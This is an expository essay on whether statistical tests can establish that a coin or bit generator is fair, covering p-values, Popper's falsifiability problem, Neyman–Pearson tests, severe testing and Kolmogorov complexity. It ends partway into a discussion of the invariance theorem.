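# Can a statistical test prove that a random generator is fair? Evidence, betting odds and hidden predictability

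## What does it mean to call a coin or a generator fair?

A random generator is any device or program that produces a sequence of bits (zeros and ones) that someone offers as random. Engineers use generators to make cryptographic keys and run simulations. A coin with a 0 on one face and a 1 on the other is about the simplest generator. To test a generator statistically, a tester collects a long run of its bits and looks for patterns.

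Suppose a seller offers a box that prints bits and says that the box is fair. The buyer may not open it and can only examine the printout. *Randomness Tests* (Shen, 2020) starts from much the same position, where we have a coin that may be lopsided, or a bit generator that may be faulty, and can only run it and look at the results. Whether the printout can settle whether the box is fair depends on exactly what the seller has promised.

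### Two conditions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a collection of randomness tests. The manual for these tests, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), uses an ideal coin as the benchmark. Each flip gives 0 or 1, each with probability exactly one half, and the flips are independent of each other. From here on, "fair" means that both conditions hold. Two events are independent when the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. A fair source therefore produces 11 as its next two bits with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and any particular string of ten bits with probability 1 in 1,024.

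Either condition can fail while the other holds. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time may still have independent tosses, in which case two heads in a row have probability 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. Conversely, a box could toss a fair coin once, print the result as 0 or 1, and alternate from then on. It would print 010101... half the time and 101010... the other half, so each position would be equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. But 00 would never appear, and the first bit would determine all the rest. Fourmilab's *HotBits Pseudorandom Generator* warns that a test that only counted ones and zeros would rate the alternating sequence as perfectly random.

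Real coin tosses narrowly fail the second condition. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.01%, but the coin landed on the side it had started from 178,079 times, or 50.77%. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had predicted about 51% in 2007, reasoning that a tossed coin wobbles and so spends more of its flight with the starting side up. People in the 2023 study nearly always started a toss with the coin lying as it had last landed, so each result was slightly more likely to repeat the previous one than to differ from it. Anyone who had bet on a repeat every time, at even money, would have won about 1.5 cents per dollar staked.

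The lean also varied a lot from person to person. One tosser got the starting side on 60% of 2,800 tosses, while several others showed no lean. The lean would disappear from the record if someone chose the starting side at random before every toss, though that already requires a fair source. So it is a bit loose to call a coin fair, because fairness is a property of the whole procedure, including the person tossing.

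### The source and the printout

Probability one half and independence are properties of the source, not of the bits it produces. The source is the generator, or the coin together with the way somebody tosses it. Philosophers distinguish the "process" from the "product". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls a process random if it runs by chance, and a product random if the outcomes show no order, whatever made them.

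A chance process may well produce an object that is not random, as the philosopher Thomas Icard remarks. A fair coin can produce any sequence, even a thousand tails, so no finite printout strictly refutes fairness. It is also possible to get a usable random sample without any chance in the selection. For example, a researcher who wants a random sample of incomes can pick everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. If birth minutes are unrelated to income, the sample will serve its purpose.

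Probability theory does not help the buyer to call one printout more random than another. Shen points out that it has no notion of an individual random object, and under the fair-coin model all strings of a given length are equally probable. The buyer is paying for bits that the box has not printed yet, so the printout matters only as evidence about the source. A seller could produce an excellent printout from a box that involves no chance by copying the digits from a published random-number table.

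### Unpredictable to whom?

A seller who calls a generator "fair" may mean that its output is *balanced* or that it is *unpredictable*, and buyers tend to assume it means both. Output is balanced if zeros and ones, and longer blocks such as 00 or 0110, turn up about as often as they would from a fair source. It is unpredictable if nobody can guess the next bit correctly more than half the time.

The first claim can be true even when the second is badly false. In 1933 the mathematician David Champernowne described a sequence made by writing the counting numbers one after another. In binary, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101, so the sequence begins 011011100101... In the long run, all blocks of a given length appear equally often. But anyone who has spotted the rule can work out the bit at any position.

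A reader can check the printout for balance, but unpredictability is harder to check because it depends on who is predicting. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, defines an event as random for a predictor who uses a certain theory when everything the predictor knows about the current state leaves the event's probability unchanged. One of Eagle's illustrations is a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman says she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea, and the experimenters give her eight cups, four of them milk-first. The order of the cups has to be random to her but not to the experimenters, who need to know which cup is which to interpret her answers.

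The philosopher Tim Williamson put a difficult case to Eagle. A weak chess player cannot predict a much stronger opponent's moves, yet those moves are surely not random. Part of Eagle's reply is that the relevant predictor is a community with shared theories, and the opponent, who belongs to that community, can predict the moves. That seems right for science but fits the buyer's situation less well. If only the seller knows what the box will print, Eagle's reply correctly implies that the output is not random. But the buyer still has only a one-half chance of guessing each bit, and may be about to bet against someone who can do better. It is therefore safer for a buyer to specify who cannot predict the output, whether that is the buyer, the seller or anyone who has not seen inside the box. Output has *hidden predictability* if it looks random to most observers but someone with extra knowledge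 can predict it.

NIST's glossary entry *Random Binary Sequence* defines each bit as independent of every other and then adds "i.e., each bit is unpredictable", treating independence and unpredictability as the same thing. This is harmless for an ideal coin but can mislead when applied to real generators.

### Physical and pseudorandom generators

A physical generator takes its bits from a physical process, such as noise in an electrical circuit, the timing of a user's keystrokes or quantum effects in a semiconductor. The raw signal tends to have flaws, so the generator processes it to try to remove them. Physical sources can still be predictable. Rukhin and colleagues note that electronic noise can contain waves and other regular structures, and that some sources, such as dates and times, are quite predictable. A tossed coin is also a physical source, and ordinary mechanics treats its flight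 as deterministic. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) describes a mechanical flipper that Harvard engineers built for Persi Diaconis, the statistician behind the 51% prediction. When the machine launched a coin in exactly the same way, the coin landed the same way. Human tosses vary because people are sloppy, but according to Science News, certain magicians can get heads every time with an ordinary coin.

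A pseudorandom generator is a program that computes a long bit sequence from a short starting value, the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same bits, so any real randomness comes from the choice of seed. For example, a program that stretches a 3-bit seed into 20 bits has only 8 possible seeds, so it can produce at most 8 of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit strings. All the others have probability zero. The same argument applies whenever the output is longer than the seed, so no such generator is fair by the strict definition.

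Rukhin and colleagues observe that the program's output often appears more random than numbers from physical sources, because the computation can remove statistical traces that a physical process leaves in. When the output is meant to protect secrets, they require that earlier output should not help someone without the seed predict the next number, and that no amount of output should let that person work out the seed. Anyone who has the seed and knows the program can compute every bit in advance.

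### P-values, credences and odds

The *null hypothesis* is the hypothesis that a test tries to reject, which here is that the coin is fair. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one seen. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, gives essentially this definition. Say the buyer tosses the coin ten times and gets nine heads. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 22 are at least this lopsided, with nine or ten heads or nine or ten tails, so the p-value is about 0.02.

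In *The Value of p-Values*, Stark (2016) explains that a small p-value means either that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right and something unlikely happened. The 0.02 is not the probability that the coin is fair. A large p-value is not evidence that the coin *is* fair, either. The alternating sequence 0101010101 has exactly five ones, and every possible string is at least as lopsided as that, so its p-value on a count of ones is 1. The NIST manual describes a p-value of 1 as the appearance of perfect randomness, but only with respect to the kind of non-randomness the test assesses. If the buyer counts switches between 0 and 1 instead, only 4 of the 1,024 possible strings are as extreme as this one (the two that always switch and the two that never do), and the p-value drops to 0.004.

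A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, whereas the chance of heads is a property of the coin and the toss. The philosopher David Lewis connected the two in his Principal Principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else that bears on it, should have a credence equal to that chance. If the buyer knows that a coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, the buyer's credence in heads should be 2/3. When the chance is unknown, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* extend the principle by deriving that the credence should be the average of the possible chances, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it is the true one.

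Different beliefs about a coin can give the same average. Suppose a buyer is certain that a coin is bent but has no idea which way, and gives credence 1/2 to a 60% chance of heads and 1/2 to a 40% chance. The buyer's credence in heads on the first toss is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. So a person can accept an even bet on the next toss without believing at all that the coin is fair.

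Gamblers state probabilities as *odds*. At 3 to 1 on, a bettor risks 3 to win 1, and breaks even in the long run if the event happens three times in four. So 3 to 1 on means a probability of 75%, and in general a to b on means a/(a + b). Even odds mean 50%, and 3 to 1 against means 25%.

*Bayes' rule*, which governs how a credence should change when data come in, is also easiest to state in odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a bag holds three fair coins and one with heads on both sides, and the buyer draws one without looking. The odds are 3 to 1 that it is fair. The buyer tosses it and sees heads, which has probability 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads. The Bayes factor for "fair" is therefore 1/2, and the odds fall to 3 to 2, a probability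 of 60%. A second head lowers them to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

With enough tosses, the factors can become enormous. In their simplest analysis, Bartoš and colleagues found the recorded tosses about 10¹⁷ times more probable under the predicted same-side bias than under no such bias. The same tosses were about six times more probable if the coins had no bias towards heads or tails than if they had a small one. In the bag example, a single tail would show that the coin was fair, because a two-headed coin cannot produce it, but no sequence of tosses can rule out the fair coin with certainty.

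## Why can no finite sequence refute fairness?

One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, because the claim rules out black swans. The buyer cannot refute fairness this way, because a fair source can produce any printout. It produces any particular string of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or 1/2 multiplied by itself n times. That is 1 in 32,768 for 15 bits and about 1 in 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits, which is extremely small but not zero.

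The philosopher Karl Popper agreed that a fair coin has to show tails eventually, but pointed out that "eventually" has no deadline. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) wrote that the next 0 (tails) may come at once, after a thousand tosses, or after any other number. The claim that a 0 immediately follows every 1 does set a deadline, so a single 11 refutes it.

No finite sequence can prove fairness either. A coin that lands heads 50.0001% of the time is not fair, but it can produce every string that a fair coin can, and the probabilities can be almost the same. For example, the biased coin is 0.999998 times as likely as the fair one to produce a given string of a million tosses with exactly 500,000 heads. Even after a trillion tosses, the biased coin's expected surplus of heads would be only about twice the typical random fluctuation. If those tosses did rule out a bias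 of this size, a smaller one would still be possible.

### Popper's decision

Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. But physics is full of probability statements, which no finite set of observations can contradict. He admitted that this looked like a fatal blow to his own basic ideas.

He considered a coin that lands the same way on every toss. In practice, people would give up the hypothesis that both sides are equally likely, but the run would not contradict it. Fairness even implies that such runs will occur if the tossing goes on long enough. Finding more of these runs than expected would not contradict fairness either, because together they form one longer improbable sequence, which fairness also allows.

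If chance can explain any run, it can explain any observation. Popper imagined that particles move at random. There would then be a tiny probability that, for some period, they all move as the law of gravity requires. In a universe that lasts long enough, such a period is almost certain to occur, and perhaps we are living in one. Popper dismissed this explanation as metaphysics because it could be given whatever we observed.

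Popper's remedy was a *methodological decision*, a rule that scientists adopt even though logic doesn't require it. They treat highly improbable events as ruled out, and they never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes Popper's view that extremely rare events are not physical effects, because nobody can reproduce them at will, whereas a deviation that experimenters can reproduce falsifies the probability estimate. So Popper would not reject a coin's fairness because of one strange run of heads, but he would if the coin kept producing such runs.

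Mayo (2018), in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, adds that fairness is not unusual in this respect, since interesting scientific hypotheses are rarely open to strict logical refutation. The chapter *Statistical tests* (2016) likewise holds that evidence can justify rejecting a statistical hypothesis without entailing that it is false. Something other than entailment must then justify the rejection, and Popper himself asked where to draw the line and what entitles anyone to draw it.

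### Which improbable events?

Popper's decision resembles the older *Cournot's principle*, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) states the principle this way: an event with probability close to 1 nearly certainly occurs in a single trial. In *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, Shafer also gives the companion version: "An event with very small probability will not happen."

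Taken literally, the companion version is false of every long printout, since whatever string appears had a tiny probability of appearing. The usual fix is to restrict the principle to events that someone has singled out in advance. "Heads on all 15 tosses" qualifies if the buyer names it before tossing. A string that the buyer reads off the printout afterwards does not. (Why 15 heads would still look suspicious to someone who had named nothing is a separate puzzle.)

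Naming the event in advance is not enough either. Suppose a buyer announces that exactly 500,000 heads in a million tosses will count against the coin. A fair coin produces this result with a probability of only about 0.0008. A rule that rejects fairness whenever an event named in advance occurs and has a probability below 0.001 would therefore reject it because of an exactly even split.

The philosopher Donald Gillies tried to improve on this in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (Gillies, 1971), and Gillies (1973) made falsifiability the link between the mathematics of probability and actual experiments. Roughly, his rule rejects a hypothesis when the result falls in a set of outcomes that together have a small probability and are each much less probable than the most likely outcome. An even split is the most likely number of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin, so the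 rule doesn't reject fairness when it occurs. The rule does reject fairness after 15 heads in 15 tosses, because 7 heads is 6,435 times as probable. Popper added a note in 1972 calling Gillies's proposal a new solution.

The rule still depends on what the tester decides to count. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin 15 times. Ann counts heads. Bob writes down 101010101010101 beforehand, with 1 for heads, and counts the tosses that match it. If the coin is fair, each toss matches Bob's pattern with probability 1/2, so his count has the same distribution as Ann's, and the hypothesis of fairness gives no reason to prefer either count. Both reject fairness if their count reaches 15, which happens with a fair coin with probability 1 in 32,768. If the coin lands heads every time, Ann's count is 15 and she rejects fairness, but Bob's is 8, one of the two most likely values, so he does not. If the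 tosses alternate, starting with heads, Bob rejects fairness and Ann does not.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman raised this objection with a more striking example in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952). He considered measurements from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the hypothesis that its true mean is zero. The usual test divides the average of the measurements by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, and rejects the hypothesis if the ratio is far from zero. Neyman constructed a second ratio that replaces the average with a scaled difference between the first two measurements and adjusts the measure of spread to match. If the hypothesis is true, both ratios have the same distribution. But their product never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so when the first is 10, the second is between -0.1 and 0.1. Whenever one ratio is extreme enough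 to reject the hypothesis, the other is close to zero, its most probable value.

Redhead (1974) took the problem further in *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests*. Genin (2022) writes in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* that, as a result, competing rules may give conflicting verdicts on every sample.

Neyman showed that testers should not try several counts and go with whichever is least favourable to the hypothesis. For any set of measurements except all zeros, he could construct a ratio that had the right distribution and was infinite on exactly those measurements. In the simpler coin version, Bob waits for the printout, copies it as his pattern, and finds 15 matches every time.

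Neyman and Egon Pearson answered that a tester has to consider what might be true if the hypothesis is false. A test can go wrong by rejecting a true hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one. Neyman and Pearson put a limit on the first kind of error, then looked for the test that made the second kind as rare as possible. This approach distinguishes Ann's test from Bob's. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, Ann's test will detect the bias in about 21% of trials (0.9¹⁵), and Bob's will detect it about once in 23 million. If the tester suspects a box that tends to alternate, Bob's test is better.

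I think Neyman is basically right, though he said only that it was "highly probable" that no rational choice of test could ignore the alternatives.

 

Gillies objected that this approach restricts the alternatives artificially, and Genin notes that usually no single test does best against all of them. Ann's rule is reasonably good at detecting a coin that favours heads, but it almost never detects one that favours tails. A coin with a 90% chance of tails gives 15 heads in only one of every 10¹⁵ sets of 15 tosses, on average. The buyer therefore has to decide which faults to look for before testing the generator.

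### Fifteen heads in fifteen tosses

Suppose the buyer adopts Ann's rule in advance, tosses the coin 15 times and gets 15 heads. Under the rule, the buyer now rejects fairness. Either the coin is not fair, or a fair coin has produced a result with a probability of 1 in 32,768. That is a good reason to stop treating the coin as fair, at least until further tosses.

As with any p-value, the 1 in 32,768 is not the probability that the coin is fair. The result also doesn't show what is wrong. The coin may have two heads, or a skilled tosser may be controlling an ordinary coin.

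The figure of 1 in 32,768 also applies only if the buyer had one try. Among 100,000 people who each toss a fair coin 15 times, about three will get all heads. Someone who keeps tossing one fair coin will need 65,534 tosses on average to get the first run of 15 heads, which a determined person could do in a few days. If the buyer hears about the run only because it was remarkable, the rule's error rate no longer applies.

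Popper would advise the buyer to toss the coin another 15 times. If the coin is fair, the probability that all 15 land heads is 1 in 32,768, the same as before. If they do all land heads, a fair coin would have produced the combined result with a probability of about 1 in a billion. Fairness is still logically possible, but the effect now seems reproducible.

If Ann's rule does not reject fairness, the buyer has learned very little. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would produce 15 heads in a row in only about 1 trial in 2,100, so the rule would nearly always miss it.

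### Falsifiable without being falsified

The arguments so far are about when a result should count as a falsification. Genin thinks any answer to this question is at least somewhat arbitrary, and asks instead which hypotheses are falsifiable. He quotes Redhead's remark that "Popper demands in science refutability, not refutation". He then gives a series of definitions of falsifiability, starting with a strict one that works for claims about swans and loosening it just enough to cover claims about coins.

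Under the strict definition, F1, a hypothesis is falsifiable if there is a method that never reaches a false conclusion, never retracts a conclusion, and eventually concludes that the hypothesis is false if and only if it is. For "all swans are white", the method is to conclude nothing until someone observes a non-white swan, and then conclude that the hypothesis is false. Fairness fails F1 because a fair coin can produce any finite string, so a method that rejects fairness after some string could be wrong. The only way to avoid that error is never to reject fairness, but then the method would not detect even a two-headed coin.

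F2 allows a small chance of error. For every limit above zero, such as 1%, there must be a method whose chance of a false conclusion is within that limit at every sample size, and whose chance of rejecting the hypothesis, if it is false, approaches 100% as the sample grows. The method may be different for each limit.

Fairness meets this criterion. For an error limit of 1%, a test can reject fairness if the share of heads after n tosses differs from one half by more than 1.63/√n. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this test rejects a fair coin at most 1% of the time at any given n. After 10,000 tosses the margin is 1.63 percentage points, and a coin with a 51% chance of heads would usually pass. After a million tosses the margin is 0.163 points, and the same coin would almost certainly fail. Since the margin keeps shrinking towards zero, the test will eventually detect any fixed bias.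 A stricter error limit requires a number larger than 1.63.

The 1% limit applies to each sample size separately. A buyer who checked after every toss and stopped at the first rejection would eventually reject a fair coin with probability 1. Genin shows that wider margins can keep the *total* chance of error over all sample sizes below the limit, and that the same hypotheses remain falsifiable under this stricter requirement.

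F3 also requires that, if the hypothesis is false, collecting more data never reduces the chance of rejecting it by more than the error limit. Many standard tests do not meet this requirement. For example, an ordinary test of fairness with a 5% limit rejects on the most lopsided counts. With six tosses, it can reject on all heads or all tails, which a fair coin produces 3.1% of the time. With eight tosses, it can still reject only on all heads or all tails, because allowing one exception would raise the error rate to 7%. A coin with a 90% chance of heads therefore fails the six-toss test 53% of the time but the eight-toss test only 43% of the time. A second team that used the larger sample would be less likely to confirm a correct rejection.

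Genin's main theorem is that, under weak assumptions, any hypothesis that satisfies F2 also satisfies F3, though possibly with a different test. So fairness satisfies F3 too. His construction partly relies on ignoring extra data at the awkward sample sizes. In the example, a buyer with eight tosses would do better to use only the first six.

The opposite hypothesis, that the coin is biased, satisfies neither F2 nor F3. To falsify it, a method would have to conclude "fair" with high probability when the coin is fair. But over the same number of tosses, a coin with a small enough bias behaves almost identically, so the method would wrongly conclude "fair" about that coin nearly as often. In Genin's terms, the falsifiable hypotheses are the *closed* sets of probability distributions, those that contain every distribution their members get arbitrarily close to. Heads probabilities of 50.1%, 50.01%,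 50.001% and so on are all biased but get arbitrarily close to 50%, which is fair, so "biased" is not closed. The hypothesis "exactly 50%" is closed because it contains only one distribution.

This improves on merely saying that fairness is unfalsifiable. But Genin's coin example assumes that the tosses are independent and concerns only the chance of heads. He acknowledges that some such assumption is necessary, but a buyer who suspects the box cannot assume independence. The alternating box from earlier would print half ones forever, so the method above would never reject it.

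### Passing a severe test

Under F2 and F3, a biased coin will probably fail in the end, but they do not determine how impressed the buyer should be by a coin that has passed so far. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, examine what a test result supports once the data are in. According to Genin's summary of their standard, evidence tests a hypothesis severely if it would very probably have been less favourable to the hypothesis had the hypothesis been false.

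Exact fairness can never meet this standard, because a very slightly biased coin could easily have produced tosses that agree with it just as well. Genin regards "the coin is precisely fair" as a model example of a falsifiable hypothesis, so he declines to equate falsifiability with severe testability. The hypothesis can be falsifiable without being severely testable because a method can be good at catching false claims of fairness in the long run even if no finite record is strong evidence that the chance is exactly one half.

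Mayo argues that a method which always rejects provides no evidence, because it would reject even when that was a mistake. This was a reply to people who say they already know their models are false, but it also applies to anyone who thinks testing is pointless because no physical coin is exactly fair, and who would reject fairness without tossing.

A buyer can severely test less exact claims. Suppose that 10,000 independent tosses give exactly 5,000 heads. If the chance of heads were 51%, more than 5,000 heads would come up about 98% of the time, so the claim that the chance is below 51% has passed a fairly severe test. If the chance were 50.1%, more than 5,000 heads would come up only about 58% of the time. The same tosses are therefore poor evidence that the chance is below 50.1%, and a buyer who needs that much precision must toss the coin many more times.

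## Why are some sequences suspicious if all are equally likely?

In a play by Tom Stoppard, Rosencrantz and Guildenstern see a coin land heads 85 times in a row. Shen asks whether they should reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. They probably should, since the probability of a fair coin doing this is only 2⁻⁸⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵. But every other sequence of 85 fair tosses has the same probability, and nobody would reject the hypothesis after seeing an ordinary mix of heads and tails.

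So a sequence's improbability is not enough by itself to reject fairness. If it were, Rosencrantz could toss any coin 85 times and reject its fairness whatever the result, because the exact sequence he got would have been very improbable.

Naming the event in advance, the usual fix from the previous section, rules this out but is too strict. Shen imagines buying a book called *A Million Random Digits* and finding that it contains only zeros. The buyer has good reason to complain, even without having predicted the zeros. The same is true if the digits are those of 8.5π, which hardly anyone would think of before studying the book. People also often have the data before they have a hypothesis, as Kepler did with the planets.

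Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, loosen the rule by letting the tester specify the event afterwards, as long as the specification is independent of the outcome. They argue that some specifications are so short that someone could naturally have written them beforehand. One of their examples is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who drew lots for the top line on the ballot. Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. If each draw had been an even chance, the probability of 40 or more Democratic wins would have been about 1 in 52 billion. A tester could think of checking whether a clerk's draws favour his own party without seeing the results.

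### Counting the coincidences

Even a short specification needs a penalty, because there are many short specifications. If N people each choose a test in advance, and each test has a probability of at most ε of rejecting a fair coin, then the probability that at least one test rejects it is at most Nε, the sum of the individual limits. With 100 tests at 0.1% each, this probability could be as high as 10%. The *Bonferroni correction* is based on this bound. If 1,000 researchers each test a true null hypothesis at the 5% level, they should expect about 50 false discoveries.

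Shen admits that the correction can seem unfair. A researcher whose test rejected the coin may protest that she knew nothing of the other 99 and that their work cannot weaken hers. He finds it hard to give her a really convincing answer. Her test does have the error rate she claimed, but, as with the run of 15 heads, a reader who hears of the result only because it was striking cannot rely on that rate.

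If N possible events are at least as remarkable as the one observed, and each has probability at most ε, the fair figure to quote is Nε. When someone notices a coincidence afterwards, N has to include the tests that people might have made. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked whether three stars that form an equilateral triangle call for a hidden cause. Émile Borel replied that an angle of 13°42′51.7″ between two stars would strike nobody as odd, because nobody would have asked about that angle before measuring it. An equilateral triangle does stand out, but Borel still advised caution about it, because a very large number of circumstances can look remarkable from one point of view or another.

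Shen gives a real case in which N is hard to settle. The official results of the 2014 referendum in Sevastopol, Crimea, listed 306,258 registered voters, 274,101 ballots and 262,041 votes for joining Russia. The number of ballots is the whole number closest to 89.5% of registered voters, and the number of yes votes is the whole number closest to 95.6% of ballots. Only about one possible turnout in 306 is that close to a round tenth of a percent, as is one possible yes count in 274, so the probability of both is roughly 1 in 84,000. But people might also have noticed repeated digits, or round numbers elsewhere. Shen cites a rough estimate that puts the corrected probability at no more than 0.1%, and adds that similar anomalies had appeared in earlier elections, so the suspicion did not arise entirely after people saw these results.

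Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, started from the same disagreement between Bertrand and Borel. They sided with Bertrand about any single group of stars because they thought no test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about it. They proposed the limits on long-run error described earlier, but these do not answer the buyer's question about one particular box.

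### Measuring how remarkable a string is

To apply Borel's correction, a tester needs a way to count the events at least as remarkable as a given one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had the main idea in the early nineteenth century. Vitányi's *Randomness* quotes his explanation that a hundred heads in a row seem extraordinary because sequences without an easily grasped rule vastly outnumber those with one.

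In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently made this precise. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. A million zeros need only a short program, such as "print 0 a million times". For a typical jumble, no program is much shorter than "print" followed by the string itself, so the complexity is about the same as the string's length.

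Most strings are jumbles in this sense because there are too few short programs to print them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the strings can be compressed by more than c bits. For example, fewer than one in a million 1,000-bit strings can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

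The same counting gives the missing N. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ descriptions of k bits or fewer, so fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ tests are at least as simple as one with a k-bit description. If "all heads" takes 20 bits to describe, the corrected probability of 85 heads is at most 2²¹ × 2⁻⁸⁵ = 2⁻⁶⁴, which is still less than 1 in 10¹⁹. Rosencrantz's jumble takes about 85 bits to describe, so the correction cancels its tiny probability.

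A pattern that nobody predicted can also count as evidence against fairness. Shen's *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* gives the example of a string of 1,000 tosses that looks random until somebody points out that every third bit alternates between 0 and 1. Given the first of these 333 bits, a program can work out the other 332, so the whole string can be described in far fewer than 1,000 bits. Nobody named this pattern before the tossing, but anyone could have named the set of all strings that compress by a large amount. That set is a single test, and a fair coin has only a small probability of producing any string in it.

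For a string x of n bits, the *randomness deficiency* is n minus the complexity of x, where the program is given n as input. It is the number of bits that the shortest description saves compared with writing x out in full. Vitányi and Shen both state the theorem that makes the deficiency a universal measure of non-randomness. For any computable statistical test, strings that fail it badly have a large deficiency, up to a constant that depends on the test but not on the string.

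The proof turns a test into a method of compression. Suppose a tester rejects fairness if 1,000 tosses give 400 heads or fewer. A fair coin does this about once in 7 billion trials, a probability of roughly 2⁻³³, so the test rejects about 2⁹⁶⁷ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A program can list the rejected strings in order and print the one at a given position. The position takes about 967 bits to specify, which is 33 fewer than the string itself, but the program's length must be added. That length is the constant in the theorem, and here it could easily exceed 33 bits. The theorem is therefore much more informative about long printouts and large faults than about short printouts and small faults.

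The size of a sequence's deficiency depends on what the tester already has. Shen notes that people would not believe a sequence came from coin tosses if it repeated one observed earlier, however complex the earlier one was. Digits copied from a published table of random digits may be incompressible on their own, but someone who has the table can describe them by page number. The remedy is to measure complexity given everything known before the experiment.

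### Patterns can be found but not ruled out

No program can compute the deficiency of every string, but a program can approximate it from below. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes running all possible programs in parallel and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. Each shorter program found lowers the upper bound on the string's complexity and raises the lower bound on its deficiency. But an even shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will eventually print the string or run forever.

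No procedure can calculate the complexity of every string, because its existence would lead to a contradiction. If there were such a procedure, a program could use it to check the million-bit strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a million. Such a string exists, because there are not enough shorter programs to print all the million-bit strings. But this program would need to contain only the procedure and the number one million, which might take a few thousand bits. A program of a few thousand bits would then print a string whose shortest program is at least a million bits long, which is impossible.

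Mathematical proof can't identify most incompressible strings either. Vitányi considers any sound formal system, meaning one that proves only true statements, that can be described in f bits. If the system could prove that a string much longer than f bits was incompressible, a short program could find the proof and print the string, which would contradict the theorem. The system can therefore prove incompressibility for only finitely many strings, although most long strings are incompressible.

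For the buyer, this means that compression can give strong evidence against fairness but cannot prove that the source is fair. If an ordinary file compressor shortens the printout by a dozen bytes, a fair source had only about a 2⁻⁹⁶ chance of producing such a compressible printout. The buyer should reject fairness even after correcting for trying thousands of compressors. If the compressor saves nothing, a shorter description may still exist. Vitányi notes that the digits of π pass the usual statistical tests, although a few lines of code generate them. Every output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits has an enormous randomness deficiency, but finding the seed may take more computing time than anyone has.

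### Teads and hails

All this assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a short description. Fitelson and Osherson (2015) argue in *Remarks on “Random Sequences”* that people need not agree, and that common tests of randomness depend on the vocabulary the tester uses to record the tosses.

Their main example is the runs test. A *run* is an unbroken stretch of the same result, so HTTHTHHHT has six runs and HHHHHTTTT has two. In nine tosses of a fair coin, the probability of six or more runs is 0.363, which is unremarkable. The probability of two or fewer is 0.035, so by the usual 5% standard the second string counts as evidence against fairness.

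Fitelson and Osherson then introduce two new words. On tosses 1, 4 and 9, a head is a "hail" and a tail is a "tead". On all other tosses it is the other way round, so that a tail is a hail and a head is a tead. With h for hail and t for tead, the two strings become:

| Heads and tails | Runs | Hails and teads | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTHTHHHT | 6 | hhhhhtttt | 2 |
| HHHHHTTTT | 2 | htththhht | 6 |

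The verdicts have swapped. The probabilities are still 0.363 and 0.035, because the coin gives independent, equally likely heads and tails if and only if it does the same for hails and teads. The two versions give opposite verdicts on the same hypothesis from the same tosses.

A count of heads has the same problem. If we swap heads and tails at a different set of positions, HTTHTHHHT becomes nine identical results, which have a probability of only 0.004 with a fair coin. The same swap turns nine tails in a row into an ordinary mixture. Bob did something similar in the previous section when he counted matches with a pattern instead of heads.

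Fitelson and Osherson argue that hails are no more artificial than heads. The definition of a hail mentions the position of the toss, but so would the definition of a head for a person who grew up with hails and teads. To that person, a head is a hail on tosses 1, 4 and 9 and a tead on the others. Fitelson and Osherson conclude that testers should abandon such tests, and that belief in a coin's fairness should ideally rest on an inspection of the mechanism.

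### The reply, and what it leaves open

The *invariance theorem* of algorithmic information theory gives a partial answer. For any two general-purpose programming languages, a string's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This is because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the string.

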